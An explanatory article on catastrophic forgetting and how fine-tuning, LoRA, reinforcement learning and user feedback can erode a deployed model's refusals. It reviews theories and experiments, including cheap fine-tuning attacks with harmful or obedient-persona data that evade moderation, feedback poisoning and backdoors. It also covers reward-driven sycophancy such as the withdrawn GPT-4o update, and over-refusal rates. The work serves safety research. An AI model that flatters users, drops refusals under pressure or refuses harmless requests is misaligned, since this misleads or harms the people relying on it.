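# Catastrophic forgetting and the safety risks of updating deployed AI models from feedback

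## How deployed models are updated and how updates go wrong

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a neural network on something new causes it to lose much of something it had already learned. Researchers first described it in small laboratory networks in the late 1980s. It matters for AI safety because companies keep training their models after release, often on data from users. This further training can weaken what a model learned about refusing dangerous requests. Such updates can also teach a model to please the people who rate its answers, and they give dishonest raters a way to change a product that other people rely on.

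A chat assistant that answers health questions from the public might explain which painkillers are unsafe to take together, but decline to say how to poison a relative without a doctor noticing. Declining a harmful request is called a refusal. Most studies of updates measure this safety behaviour, partly because refusals are easy to count.

### What changes when a model learns

The assistant runs on a neural network, which is made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start random, and training adjusts them until the outputs are useful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes learning as this adjustment. Good behaviour is stored in these weights too, not in a separate part of the network. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment,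 Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that later training changes the same weights that made a model refuse harmful requests.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, newer set of data. In the simplest version, the data are requests paired with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. Fine-tuning can take very little data. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and mentions improvements with 50 to 100. Researchers call it benign fine-tuning when the data, such as a pharmacy's polite exchanges with its customers, contain nothing harmful.

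Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones, called the adapter. Suppose one layer of the assistant has a weight table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA instead trains two smaller tables: B, with 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and A, with 32 rows and 4,096 columns. The layer then computes with W + BA. Together, B and A hold about 262,000 numbers, less than 2 percent as many as W. The number 32 is the adapter's rank and the default at Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, according to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*.

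The Virginia lesson also lists reduced forgetting among LoRA's advantages, since the base weights stay frozen. Freezing them guarantees that removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but not that the assistant will keep refusing the same requests while the adapter is in use. The assistant then answers with W + BA, and experiments are needed to show whether a small BA is enough to change what it refuses.

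Reinforcement learning trains the assistant on answers it writes itself, without example answers to imitate. Each answer receives a score, called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score reflects how good an answer was but not why, so training reinforces whatever raised the score, including habits nobody intended.

Preference tuning makes an assistant more likely to give answers people rated well and less likely to give those they rated badly. Typically, a rater sees two answers and picks one. Developers can train a second network, a reward model, to predict these picks, then use its predictions as the reward signal. The usual formula puts the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two answers' scores. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73 percent. A shorter method, direct preference optimization,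 skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant's weights so that the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the assistant before tuning.

Each of these methods produces a new set of weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, and a rollback returns a service to an earlier checkpoint.

### Where the idea of forgetting comes from

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) traces the discovery of the problem to two papers. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums with one, such as 1 + 6, until it got them right. They then trained it on sums with two, and it lost the ability to do the sums with one. In a second experiment, modeled on a classic test of human memory for word lists, they found the same abrupt loss, whereas people forget gradually. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff tested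 networks of several sizes and types on similar tasks and found that new learning could erase even well-learned material.

This happens because training on 2 + 6 moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the error on 2 + 6. The calculation does not include the error on 1 + 6, so nothing stops that error from rising.

Continual learning is the attempt to train a model on a sequence of tasks or a stream of data without losing what it learned before. The simplest technique is replay, which mixes examples of earlier desired behaviour into the new data so that errors on that behaviour count in training again. Transformer describes blending old data with new as one of the workarounds companies already use. Scale has not solved the problem, and Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

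### Three routes from users to weights

Most updates are periodic releases by the developer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. When a user gives the health assistant a thumbs-up, the model does not change right away. The developer stores the rating, later trains a new version on it and many others, then tests and releases that version. This is convenient for testers because the model they examine stays fixed, so their findings hold until the next release.

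In the second route, a customer fine-tunes the model through a provider. A pharmacy chain might upload its own conversations to teach the assistant its tone and product range. The provider runs the training, but the customer chooses the data and usually had no part in the original safety training. OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories of harmful output, such as illicit advice or self-harm instructions, and blocks it from deployment if too many answers in a category fail. It also keeps checkpoints from the last three passes through the data.

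OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* notice, it closed fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from remaining customers on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model underneath. Other providers are expanding. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the service opened with 14 models and has since added more than 20, and that the largest now has a trillion parameters. Customers provide the data and define the reward, and the company provides the machines. Dotson's *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (2026) reported in November that experts at Microsoft's customer firms can now rate and comment on records of what an AI agent did, and that their judgments are used in an improvement loop.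 The same platform lets firms apply reinforcement learning to some models with their own data.

The third route is near-continuous updating from live use, in which users' reactions become reward signals within hours. The best-documented case is the coding tool Cursor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new checkpoint can go live as often as every five hours after automated tests. These are still periodic releases, so the model doesn't change in mid-conversation, but the interval is hours instead of months, which leaves less time for safety testing. The Oxford group imagines a coding assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. After six months, its users would be working with different weights from those the evaluators tested.

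### Memories and documents

Much of what looks like learning doesn't change the model's weights. If the health assistant recalls that a user is allergic to penicillin, the software has stored a line of text and added it to the model's input at the start of the next conversation. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software similarly looks up relevant documents and adds them to the request. A false memory or a dangerous document can do harm while it is there, but an operator can find and delete it.

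Developers do not know how to reliably remove one bad lesson from a network, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes. The weights do not store each lesson as a separate entry that can be deleted. Developers can train the model again and hope the correction holds, or roll back to an earlier version and lose every good change made since. If the lesson was trained into an adapter, an operator can quickly detach the whole adapter but cannot remove only that lesson.

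### How common live updating is at the end of 2026

Companies have moved much faster on storing memories for deployed models than on updating their weights. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, an article in the applied AI newsletter Gradient Flow, counts more than 20 startups built around some form of continual learning, using the term loosely enough to include stored memories and revised instructions. These two forms are arriving first because they are cheap and easy to reverse. The article argues that routine weight updates will come later because businesses want answers on forgetting, poisoned data and rollback before they let a deployed model change.

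Developers still rarely update a deployed model's weights from live use. In October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed language models as "largely static", and Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* treats models that learn on the job as a future development. However, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January that Google was exploring whether models can keep learning after training ends, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Cursor shows that fast updating works commercially for one kind of product, where users react within the hour and code gives a fairly clear signal. Developers disclose little about how often they change a model, so it is hard to know how many other firms do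 something similar.

Cost also affects who gets their own updated weights. A model runs efficiently only when thousands of conversations use the same weights at once, and Patel estimates that serving a single user from a private full set might take a hundred times as much computing. Large firms can afford their own copy. Other users are more likely to get a small adapter, a memory file, or a shared model updated from users' feedback. In a shared model, anything harmful learned from one user's feedback affects all the others.

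### Three ways an update can harm safety

The simplest failure is that a model loses behaviour it learned earlier. The pharmacy chain fine-tunes the health assistant on ten thousand courteous answers about opening hours and cough syrup. None of them mentions poison or contains a refusal, yet afterwards the assistant answers some requests it used to decline. It lost some of its earlier behaviour during the new training, as McCloskey and Cohen's network lost its sums with one.

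An update can also go wrong when the model learns exactly what raters reward, but raters reward the wrong thing. People tend to like agreement and praise, so a model tuned on their ratings may drift into sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. This happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The same process can weaken refusals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical case in which users argue with refusals, many of them for good reasons, and show satisfaction when the model gives in. A model that learns from their satisfaction will give in more often. This involves no attack and, strictly speaking, no forgetting, because the model learned from the new data to refuse less.

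Attackers can also deliberately poison the feedback, by giving dishonest ratings or crafted conversations so that the next update changes the model as they want. They may want something crude, such as racist answers, or they may want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Patel names backdoors as an open problem for any system that merges lessons from many users.

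The three causes can look identical from outside, since in each case the assistant refused a request in March and complies in April. But they need different remedies. Replay should help where forgetting has weakened the refusals. Where the ratings favour giving in, replay works against the reward signal, and the developer would do better to change what the signal rewards. If an attacker is responsible, the developer needs ways to find and discount the dishonest data. An experiment on one cause is therefore weak evidence about defences against another.

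### Counting refusals

Two rates describe refusal behaviour, and each is misleading on its own. The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers as asked. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. For example, the developer might test the health assistant on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that resemble them, such as the question about painkillers.

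| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmful compliance rate | Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 200 | 3% | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Update A | 48 of 200 | 24% | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| Update B | 0 of 200 | 0% | 130 of 200 | 65% |

Update B has the lowest rate of harmful compliance of the three models, but it is useless to most people with a medical question. A program that refused every request would have a rate of zero. Update A improves on over-refusal, but it now helps with one harmful request in four. OpenAI's 13 categories all concern harmful output, so a fine-tuned model that refused as often as Update B could pass all of them.

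The numbers also depend on how testers score replies. A model damaged by bad training may answer a harmful request with nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor help. This counts as compliance if testers check only for refusal phrases, but not if they check whether the answer is useful. The choice of baseline also matters. In the Microsoft loop that Dotson describes, each improved version becomes the next baseline. If a team compares each monthly version only with the previous one, a rise of one percentage point in harmful compliance can pass as noise every time and add up to twelve points in a year.

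Sycophancy can increase without changing either rate. For example, if the assistant starts telling users that their plan to stop taking a prescribed drug is brave, it is still answering an ordinary question and hasn't refused anything.

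## Theoretical accounts of why new training weakens refusals

Training on the pharmacy chain's data changes the same weights that make the health assistant refuse, so some loss of refusals is unsurprising. It is harder to explain why a hundred ordinary examples can remove most of a model's refusals but leave its general knowledge largely intact, as the experiments in the next section show. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which are compatible with each other.

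### Interference

Suppose a safety loss measures how badly a model does at refusing what it should, and safety training has minimized that loss. The slope at a minimum is zero, so how much a small change to the weights raises the loss depends on how sharply the loss curves upward. If d is the vector of weight changes, the loss rises by about ½ d′Hd, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

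With two weights and H = diag(100, 1), the loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, and the formula becomes ½(100d₁² + d₂²). If d = (0.1, 1.0), the first change adds ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 and the second adds ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5, so the loss rises by 1.0. The two changes contribute equally even though the first is one tenth the size of the second. An update of the same total length would raise the loss by about 0.5 if it pointed entirely along the second weight, and by about 50 if it pointed entirely along the first.

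For language models, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derive the same formula. Both measure the loss as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. If the old assistant refused a request 99 percent of the time and the new one refuses it half the time, the divergence is 0.64. Close to the old weights, the curvature of this divergence equals the Fisher information matrix. The matrix's diagonal entries, which researchers can estimate from gradients, show how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to each weight.

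Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turns this picture into a training method. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) gives its loss as

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the loss on the new task, θ*_A,ᵢ is the value weight i had after the old task, Fᵢ is its Fisher entry and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring tying each weight to its old value, with a stiffer spring where the old task depends more on that weight. Suppose that in the two-weight example, any changes with d₁ + d₂ = 1 fit the pharmacy data. Plain gradient descent moves both weights by 0.5 and raises the safety loss by 12.6. With a light penalty, training settles near (0.01, 0.99), which fits the pharmacy data almost as well and raises the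 safety loss by only 0.5.

The method treats each weight separately, so it misses cases where two weights matter only in combination. Its formula also holds only near the old weights. It requires Fisher entries computed on the behaviour to be protected, which Luo and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for large-scale training. In a replication on altered images of handwritten digits, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the penalty greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning. Classifying digits is very different from refusing requests, but later trials have tested similar penalties on refusals.

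If interference is the cause, damage should depend on how much of an update lies along the steep directions of the safety loss, so two updates of equal size could do very different amounts of harm. Springer and colleagues tested this on two small models and seven datasets, using d′Fd, computed from each model's total weight change, as a score for this overlap. When they trained all the weights, the score was higher for harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary data, with one exception. When they trained LoRA adapters, the score did not correspond to the harm.

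Two other results count against the simplest version of the account. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that Fisher-weighted weight change explained 58 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image network, while another measure explained 96 percent. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on the 100 examples in an ordinary dataset whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Harmful compliance rates were still 53 to 55 percent, compared with 63 to 83 percent for random examples. When conflict was measured a second way, the low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones in one of three comparisons. Gradient conflict therefore affects the severity of the loss, but low conflict does not prevent it. The experiment is less decisive about curvature, because it compared gradient directions before training and did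 not calculate d′Hd for the later updates.

### Updates that start out harmless

A model has billions of weights, and refusals seem to depend on a small number of directions in the space of those weights. A random update would barely move the model along those directions. If 1,000 out of 8 billion directions matter, they receive on average one eight-millionth of the update's squared length. Springer and colleagues prove a result of this kind. They argue that real fine-tuning weakens refusals much more because an update can start at right angles to the safety-critical directions and still curve into them.

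Their argument idealises training as a smooth path that always runs straight down the slope of the fine-tuning loss. It also assumes that the original model already gives exactly the desired distribution of safe answers, an assumption they say can be relaxed. If g is the slope at the start, the change in the weights after a short time t is

−t g + (t²/2) ∇g g + smaller terms

The first term is the initial direction and the second is the acceleration, which arises because the slope changes as the weights move. The authors then impose three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

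- Almost all the curvature of the safety loss lies in a few directions, each with curvature of at least λ.
- The initial slope g has almost no component in those directions.
- The acceleration does have a component in them, of at least a certain size γ.

Under these conditions, the drift into the critical directions grows as t². Since the safety loss grows as the square of the drift, Springer and colleagues conclude that early in training the loss rises at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the loss by sixteen, so safety would seem stable for a long time and then decline suddenly. A defence that checks for overlap with the critical directions only at the first step would miss the later drift.

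The main proof has a gap, however. Its estimate of the loss has an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. This error matters because the safe region may be curved. For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and a safety loss of ½(y − x²/2)². At the starting point (0, 0), only the y direction is steep. A fine-tuning path with x = t and y = t²/2 starts along the flat direction and accelerates into the steep one, so it meets all three conditions, yet the safety loss stays at zero throughout. Springer and colleagues argue that changes in the critical directions along the path add only minor corrections, but in this example they cancel the entire loss. The t⁴ law needs the further assumption that the path does not bend along with the safe region.

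The experiments also did not test the law. They confirmed that the curvature is concentrated in few directions, but their overlap score is the interference formula, which does not include acceleration. A direct test would save a checkpoint every few steps and plot the safety loss against time on logarithmic axes. A slope of four would support the geometric account, while a slope of two would mean that the update overlapped with the critical directions from the start, so ordinary interference would be enough to explain the loss.

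Guo and colleagues' measurements only partly fit this account. They too found that the curvature for safety was concentrated in a few directions, more so than for science questions. But safety training had made the loss about a hundred times flatter in most layers, whereas Springer and colleagues describe alignment as lying in a sharply curved region. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the curvature in one part of the last layer rose elevenfold. Guo and colleagues attribute the failure of refusals to this sharpening, but it could also be a symptom of that failure. They measured curvature on examples from the safety training set, and a model that gives those refusals with near certainty produces tiny gradients, which make the loss look flat. Once its refusals weaken, the gradients grow and the measured curvature rises.

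### The first few tokens

A language model writes an answer one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. Qi and colleagues studied Llama-2 and Gemma models and argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training often concentrates its effect on the first few tokens. An answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, so training can succeed by changing little more than the opening.

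Suppose that when someone asks how to poison a relative, the health assistant opens with a refusal 98 percent of the time, and after any other opening it gives the harmful answer 90 percent of the time. Its harmful compliance rate is then 1.8 percent. If fine-tuning lowers the share of refusing openings to 60 percent, the rate rises to 36 percent, even though the assistant behaves the same way after each kind of opening. Training on the pharmacy's data tends to lower that share because every example teaches the model to open with something other than a refusal.

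This account predicts that restoring the opening should restore the refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama models that had lost their refusals after training on 100 ordinary examples. They made every answer begin with a fixed apology, without changing the weights. In a model that had earlier received 10,000 safety examples, harmful compliance fell from 60 percent to 2 percent, close to what the account predicts. In a model that had received only 256, it fell from 86 percent to 35 percent. The second model still answered about a third of the harmful requests after apologising, so something beyond the opening must have been missing or damaged.

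Safety training can also be made less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at each position in an answer. Changing the order of the training examples raised the average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. The paper credits this depth for better resistance to attacks that write the opening of the answer for the model. Resistance to further training is a separate matter, and measuring it would be a good test of whether shallowness is the main reason refusals weaken. If benign fine-tuning weakens refusals as quickly in models with deep suppression as in other models, shallowness isn't the main cause.

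*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualifies this account. It reports that a model's internal signs that a text is harmful become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, provided researchers insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn and read the signs there. These signs can therefore persist well past the point where safety training has stopped affecting what the model writes. Qi and colleagues themselves note that safety may have kinds of depth other than position in the answer.

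The shallow account is compatible with the interference account. The safety loss may be steepest with respect to the probabilities of the opening tokens. If so, both accounts describe the same effect, the shallow account in terms of text and the interference account in terms of weights.

### A pull back towards the pretrained model

Before safety training, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it with no safety constraints. Ji and colleagues propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that later training tends to undo alignment because the model reverts towards this pretrained state. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the idea as an elastic force that pulls the model towards the distribution of each past dataset. The force is proportional to the dataset's size multiplied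 by the change in the model's divergence from that distribution. If pretraining used 100,000 times as much text as safety training, its pull is 100,000 times as strong for the same change in divergence.

The word "force" can mislead, because the pharmacy's fine-tuning includes no pretraining text and nothing in the calculation rewards the model for returning to what it learned from that text. The claim must be that pretraining shaped the weights much more deeply than safety training did, so disturbing the weights erases the effects of safety training first.

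The interference account predicts only that new training moves a model away from its aligned behaviour, while the reversion account also predicts that the model moves back toward its pretrained distribution. A model that lost its refusals but moved further from that distribution would count against reversion. Reversion also predicts that if developers pretrained a model on text full of refusals and then briefly taught it to comply, neutral fine-tuning would bring the refusals back. If the refusals did not return, that would also count against reversion.

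Bach and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning moves an aligned model back toward its pretrained version, as predicted. They fine-tuned two models on sets of 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by the size of the gradient each example produced. The large-gradient examples reduced safety the most. They also left the Qwen model closer to its pretrained version than medium-gradient examples did (a divergence of 0.14 against 0.18). Its divergence from its aligned version was larger (0.25 against 0.17). The Llama model showed the same ordering, but even after training on the large-gradient examples it was much closer to its aligned version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51).

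This is consistent with reversion, but there is another possible explanation. The large-gradient examples were mostly classification and short-answer questions, where the dataset's answers are a few words long and the aligned model would write a paragraph. Training on terse answers might bring a model closer to its pretrained version just by removing the chat style. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients of these examples pointed from the aligned weights back towards the pretrained ones. In the final layer they did so slightly more than the gradients of medium examples, with similarities of 0.119 versus 0.104 in one part of the Qwen model and 0.104 versus 0.102 in one part of the Llama model. The middle layers showed no difference, so these measurements only weakly support the claim that reversion dominates fine-tuning.

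### Learning from the model's own answers

All these accounts focus on fine-tuning on examples that the model did not write. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own answers, which researchers call on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. At the same performance on the new task, the model lost much less of its earlier ability with reinforcement learning.

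Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's distribution of answers less than fine-tuning on outside examples does. Suppose the health assistant, asked about a dose, gives a wrong answer 60 percent of the time, a right answer in its usual wording 30 percent of the time and a right answer in an unusual wording 10 percent of the time. Rewarding correctness ideally removes the wrong answer and keeps the proportion between the right ones, so they rise to 75 and 25 percent, with a KL divergence from the old model of 0.92. Fine-tuning on outside examples that all use the unusual wording also makes the assistant always right, but it then uses that wording every time, and the divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward and a suitably simple family of models, reinforcement learning converges on the correct distribution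 closest to the original model's.

They then showed that this distance predicts forgetting. A small network learned to recognise both digits and clothing, and was then trained further only to tell odd digits from even ones. Its divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96 percent of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. In language models the figure was 71 percent. They also worked out which correct labelling of the digits required the least divergence, and ordinary training on those labels produced even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore seems to come from the distribution the model learns rather than the training algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a larger shift on the new task should damage the old one, and they did not test refusals.

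Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that on-policy data are responsible but doubt that distance is the full explanation. Across their models and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. A small Llama model trained on its own earlier answers to general-knowledge questions diverged less than one trained on a larger model's answers (39 versus 48), yet it lost more on other tasks (35 points versus 29).

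Another account models the distribution of a model's outputs as having two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Fine-tuning on outside examples spreads the distribution to cover the target, which takes probability away from the old peak, while reinforcement learning moves the new peak to the target and leaves the old one in place. In simulations with only one peak, however, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than fine-tuning on outside examples. With two peaks, it also began to cause forgetting when the target was far away. The tests on real models included two sets of safety questions, but the main results average these with other tasks.

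The reply from Luo and colleagues bears most directly on refusals. They argue that earlier studies tested reinforcement learning on old or narrow tasks, and they found substantial forgetting when they trained vision-language models on a sequence of newer and more varied ones. In their analysis, a small divergence from the original model protects an old task if it is measured on that task. Divergence measured on the new task can substitute only when the two tasks are similar. Customers' questions about opening hours are unlike requests for poison, so an assistant's answers to the first could barely change while its responses to the second change a great deal.

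Luo and colleagues also prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most B√(HK/2), where B is the range of the reward, H here is the maximum answer length in tokens, and K is the average divergence per token. If refusals are scored 0 or 1 and answers are limited to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 0.01 per token, the bound reaches 100 points and no longer limits the loss.

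Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to safety in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They study training that rewards answers a program can check, such as sums, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The ideal trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The change in safety therefore depends on the covariance between safety and this multiplier. If correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to be safe, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

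In their experiments, reinforcement learning left the average harmfulness score almost unchanged, while imitation raised it by 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 4. But in the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful answers on the largest test set rose from 10 to 16 percent after reinforcement learning, compared with 28 and 50 percent for two versions trained by imitation. The theory also leaves out the problem this section began with, because it treats the answers to each request as if training could adjust them independently. The weights are shared, so training on arithmetic can change the answer to a request about poison even if the reward was never applied to that request.

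The same formula shows how rewards from users can weaken refusals. Suppose the assistant complies with a harmful request 3 percent of the time, and users reward compliance with 1 and refusal with 0. With β = 0.2, the ideal result of training is a compliance rate of 82 percent, even though the model learns only from its own answers. Raising β to 1 limits the rate to 8 percent, but the assistant also learns less of everything else users reward.

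## Experiments that measure refusals before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can measure how much an update weakens refusals without knowing why it does. They test a model on a set of harmful requests, fine-tune it, and test the new version on the same requests. Provided nothing else has changed, the change in the harmful compliance rate, the share of these requests the model complies with, is the effect of the training. But the rate can also vary between tests because most chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Changing the system prompt, a standing instruction that usually comes before the conversation, can also change how often a model refuses.

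### The founding study

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, established this design for chat models. They assembled 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited, such as malware and fraud. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The harmful compliance rates below are strict, because they count only answers that scored 5. The researchers used the same system prompt before and after training and turned off random sampling.

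"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" compared three kinds of training data. The first was a set of 10 to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The second was ten conversations, written for the experiment, in which the assistant takes on a new identity that puts obedience first. These contained nothing toxic, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. The third was benign data from ordinary public datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers.

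| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents for GPT-3.5 and took only five weight updates for Llama. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had generalised from a handful of cases to many kinds of harmful request. The identity examples were nearly as effective, which is a problem for any provider that relies on screening customers' data for harmful content.

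The benign rows are the relevant ones for the pharmacy chain. Refusals fell less in these rows, but nobody intended them to fall. The drop was also well beyond chance, because with 330 instructions the margin of error on a rate of 16 percent is about four points. Refusals fell more for some categories of harm than for others. The fine-tuned models kept their general abilities, so the training had not simply broken them.

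### Newer models

Both models are now old, but refusals still weaken in newer ones. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* (2026), which comes closest to the pharmacy chain's situation, describes open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking-support service. On average, the share of strong refusals fell from 42.6 percent to single digits. The drop was largest when the messages still contained customers' personal details.

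*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that harmful compliance rose as much as fourfold in Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models trained on harmless data in nine languages. The change depended on both the language of the training data and the language of the test, and general capability scores did not reveal it. A developer who fine-tunes in one language and tests only in English could therefore miss an increase in harmful compliance.

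The largest survey, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), examined 100 models, including medical and legal versions already in wide use. Benign fine-tuning often changed their safety scores considerably, but not always for the worse. The same model could improve on one benchmark and get worse on another. Qi and colleagues had found a loss in every benign case they tried, but they tested only two models.

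### Safety training first or last

Developers usually finish safety training before customers add skills of their own. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, tested how this order affects forgetting. They took the pretrained Llama-2 7B model, trained it on a safety task and then on a skill, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. The skill was answering either school science questions or one of two sets of common-sense questions. The safety task was labeling statements about social groups as toxic or not, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, or responding gracefully when someone objects to an offensive remark. Each dataset had 2,261 examples, and each result is an average of three runs.

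In all nine pairings, accuracy fell more on the safety task when it was trained first than on the skill when the skill was trained first. Safety accuracy fell by 18 points on average, and skill accuracy by 4. In the worst case, accuracy on the stereotype questions dropped from 98 percent to 51.

Some of this gap comes from the tests themselves. On one set of yes-or-no common-sense questions, the model started at only 61 percent, and guessing gets 50 percent, so its score had little room to fall. The science questions make a fairer comparison because the model started at 77 percent with four options to choose from, and its accuracy fell by about one point at most. Ung and colleagues also measured how sharply the loss curved after the first task. This curvature explained 85 percent of the variation in forgetting, as the interference account would predict, though the sample was only six tasks.

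The forgetting was also uneven across social groups, which an average safety score would hide. After training on each of the three skills, the model's ability to recognise toxic statements declined most for statements about Muslims. Jewish people and Native Americans were always among the five worst-affected of the 13 groups. After training on yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell by 38 points on average, and by 10 points more for the worst-affected group.

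None of these tasks measures refusals. Ung and colleagues avoided a chat model because its refusals would have interfered with the tests. The results do show that order matters for other kinds of safety training, and that retraining on just 5 percent of the safety data can bring accuracy almost back to its earlier level.

### Which data do the damage

Alpaca and Dolly are instruction-style datasets, made up mostly of open-ended requests. Many customers instead have task-style data, such as sums or multiple-choice exam questions, where every question has one right answer. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 7B on seven task-style datasets and concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to end up with a harmful model. The topic of the data did not explain this safety. When they had another language model rewrite the same questions as instructions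 with fully worded answers, sometimes adding an obedient persona, training on the rewritten data could make the model far more dangerous.

Newer models mostly follow this pattern. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning on either Alpaca or Dolly raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 points, while fine-tuning on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly changed it by only a few points.

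*RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports a substantial loss of refusals in Llama-3.1-8B after standard LoRA training on medical exam questions. Cao and colleagues also used LoRA to train this model on the same dataset, but its harmful compliance stayed below 2 percent. The difference is presumably due to the training settings or the test requests. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that earlier studies underestimated the risk of task-style data because they used low learning rates and models with strong initial safety. In its experiments, a Mistral model that was the least safe at the start became substantially less safe even at a low learning rate.

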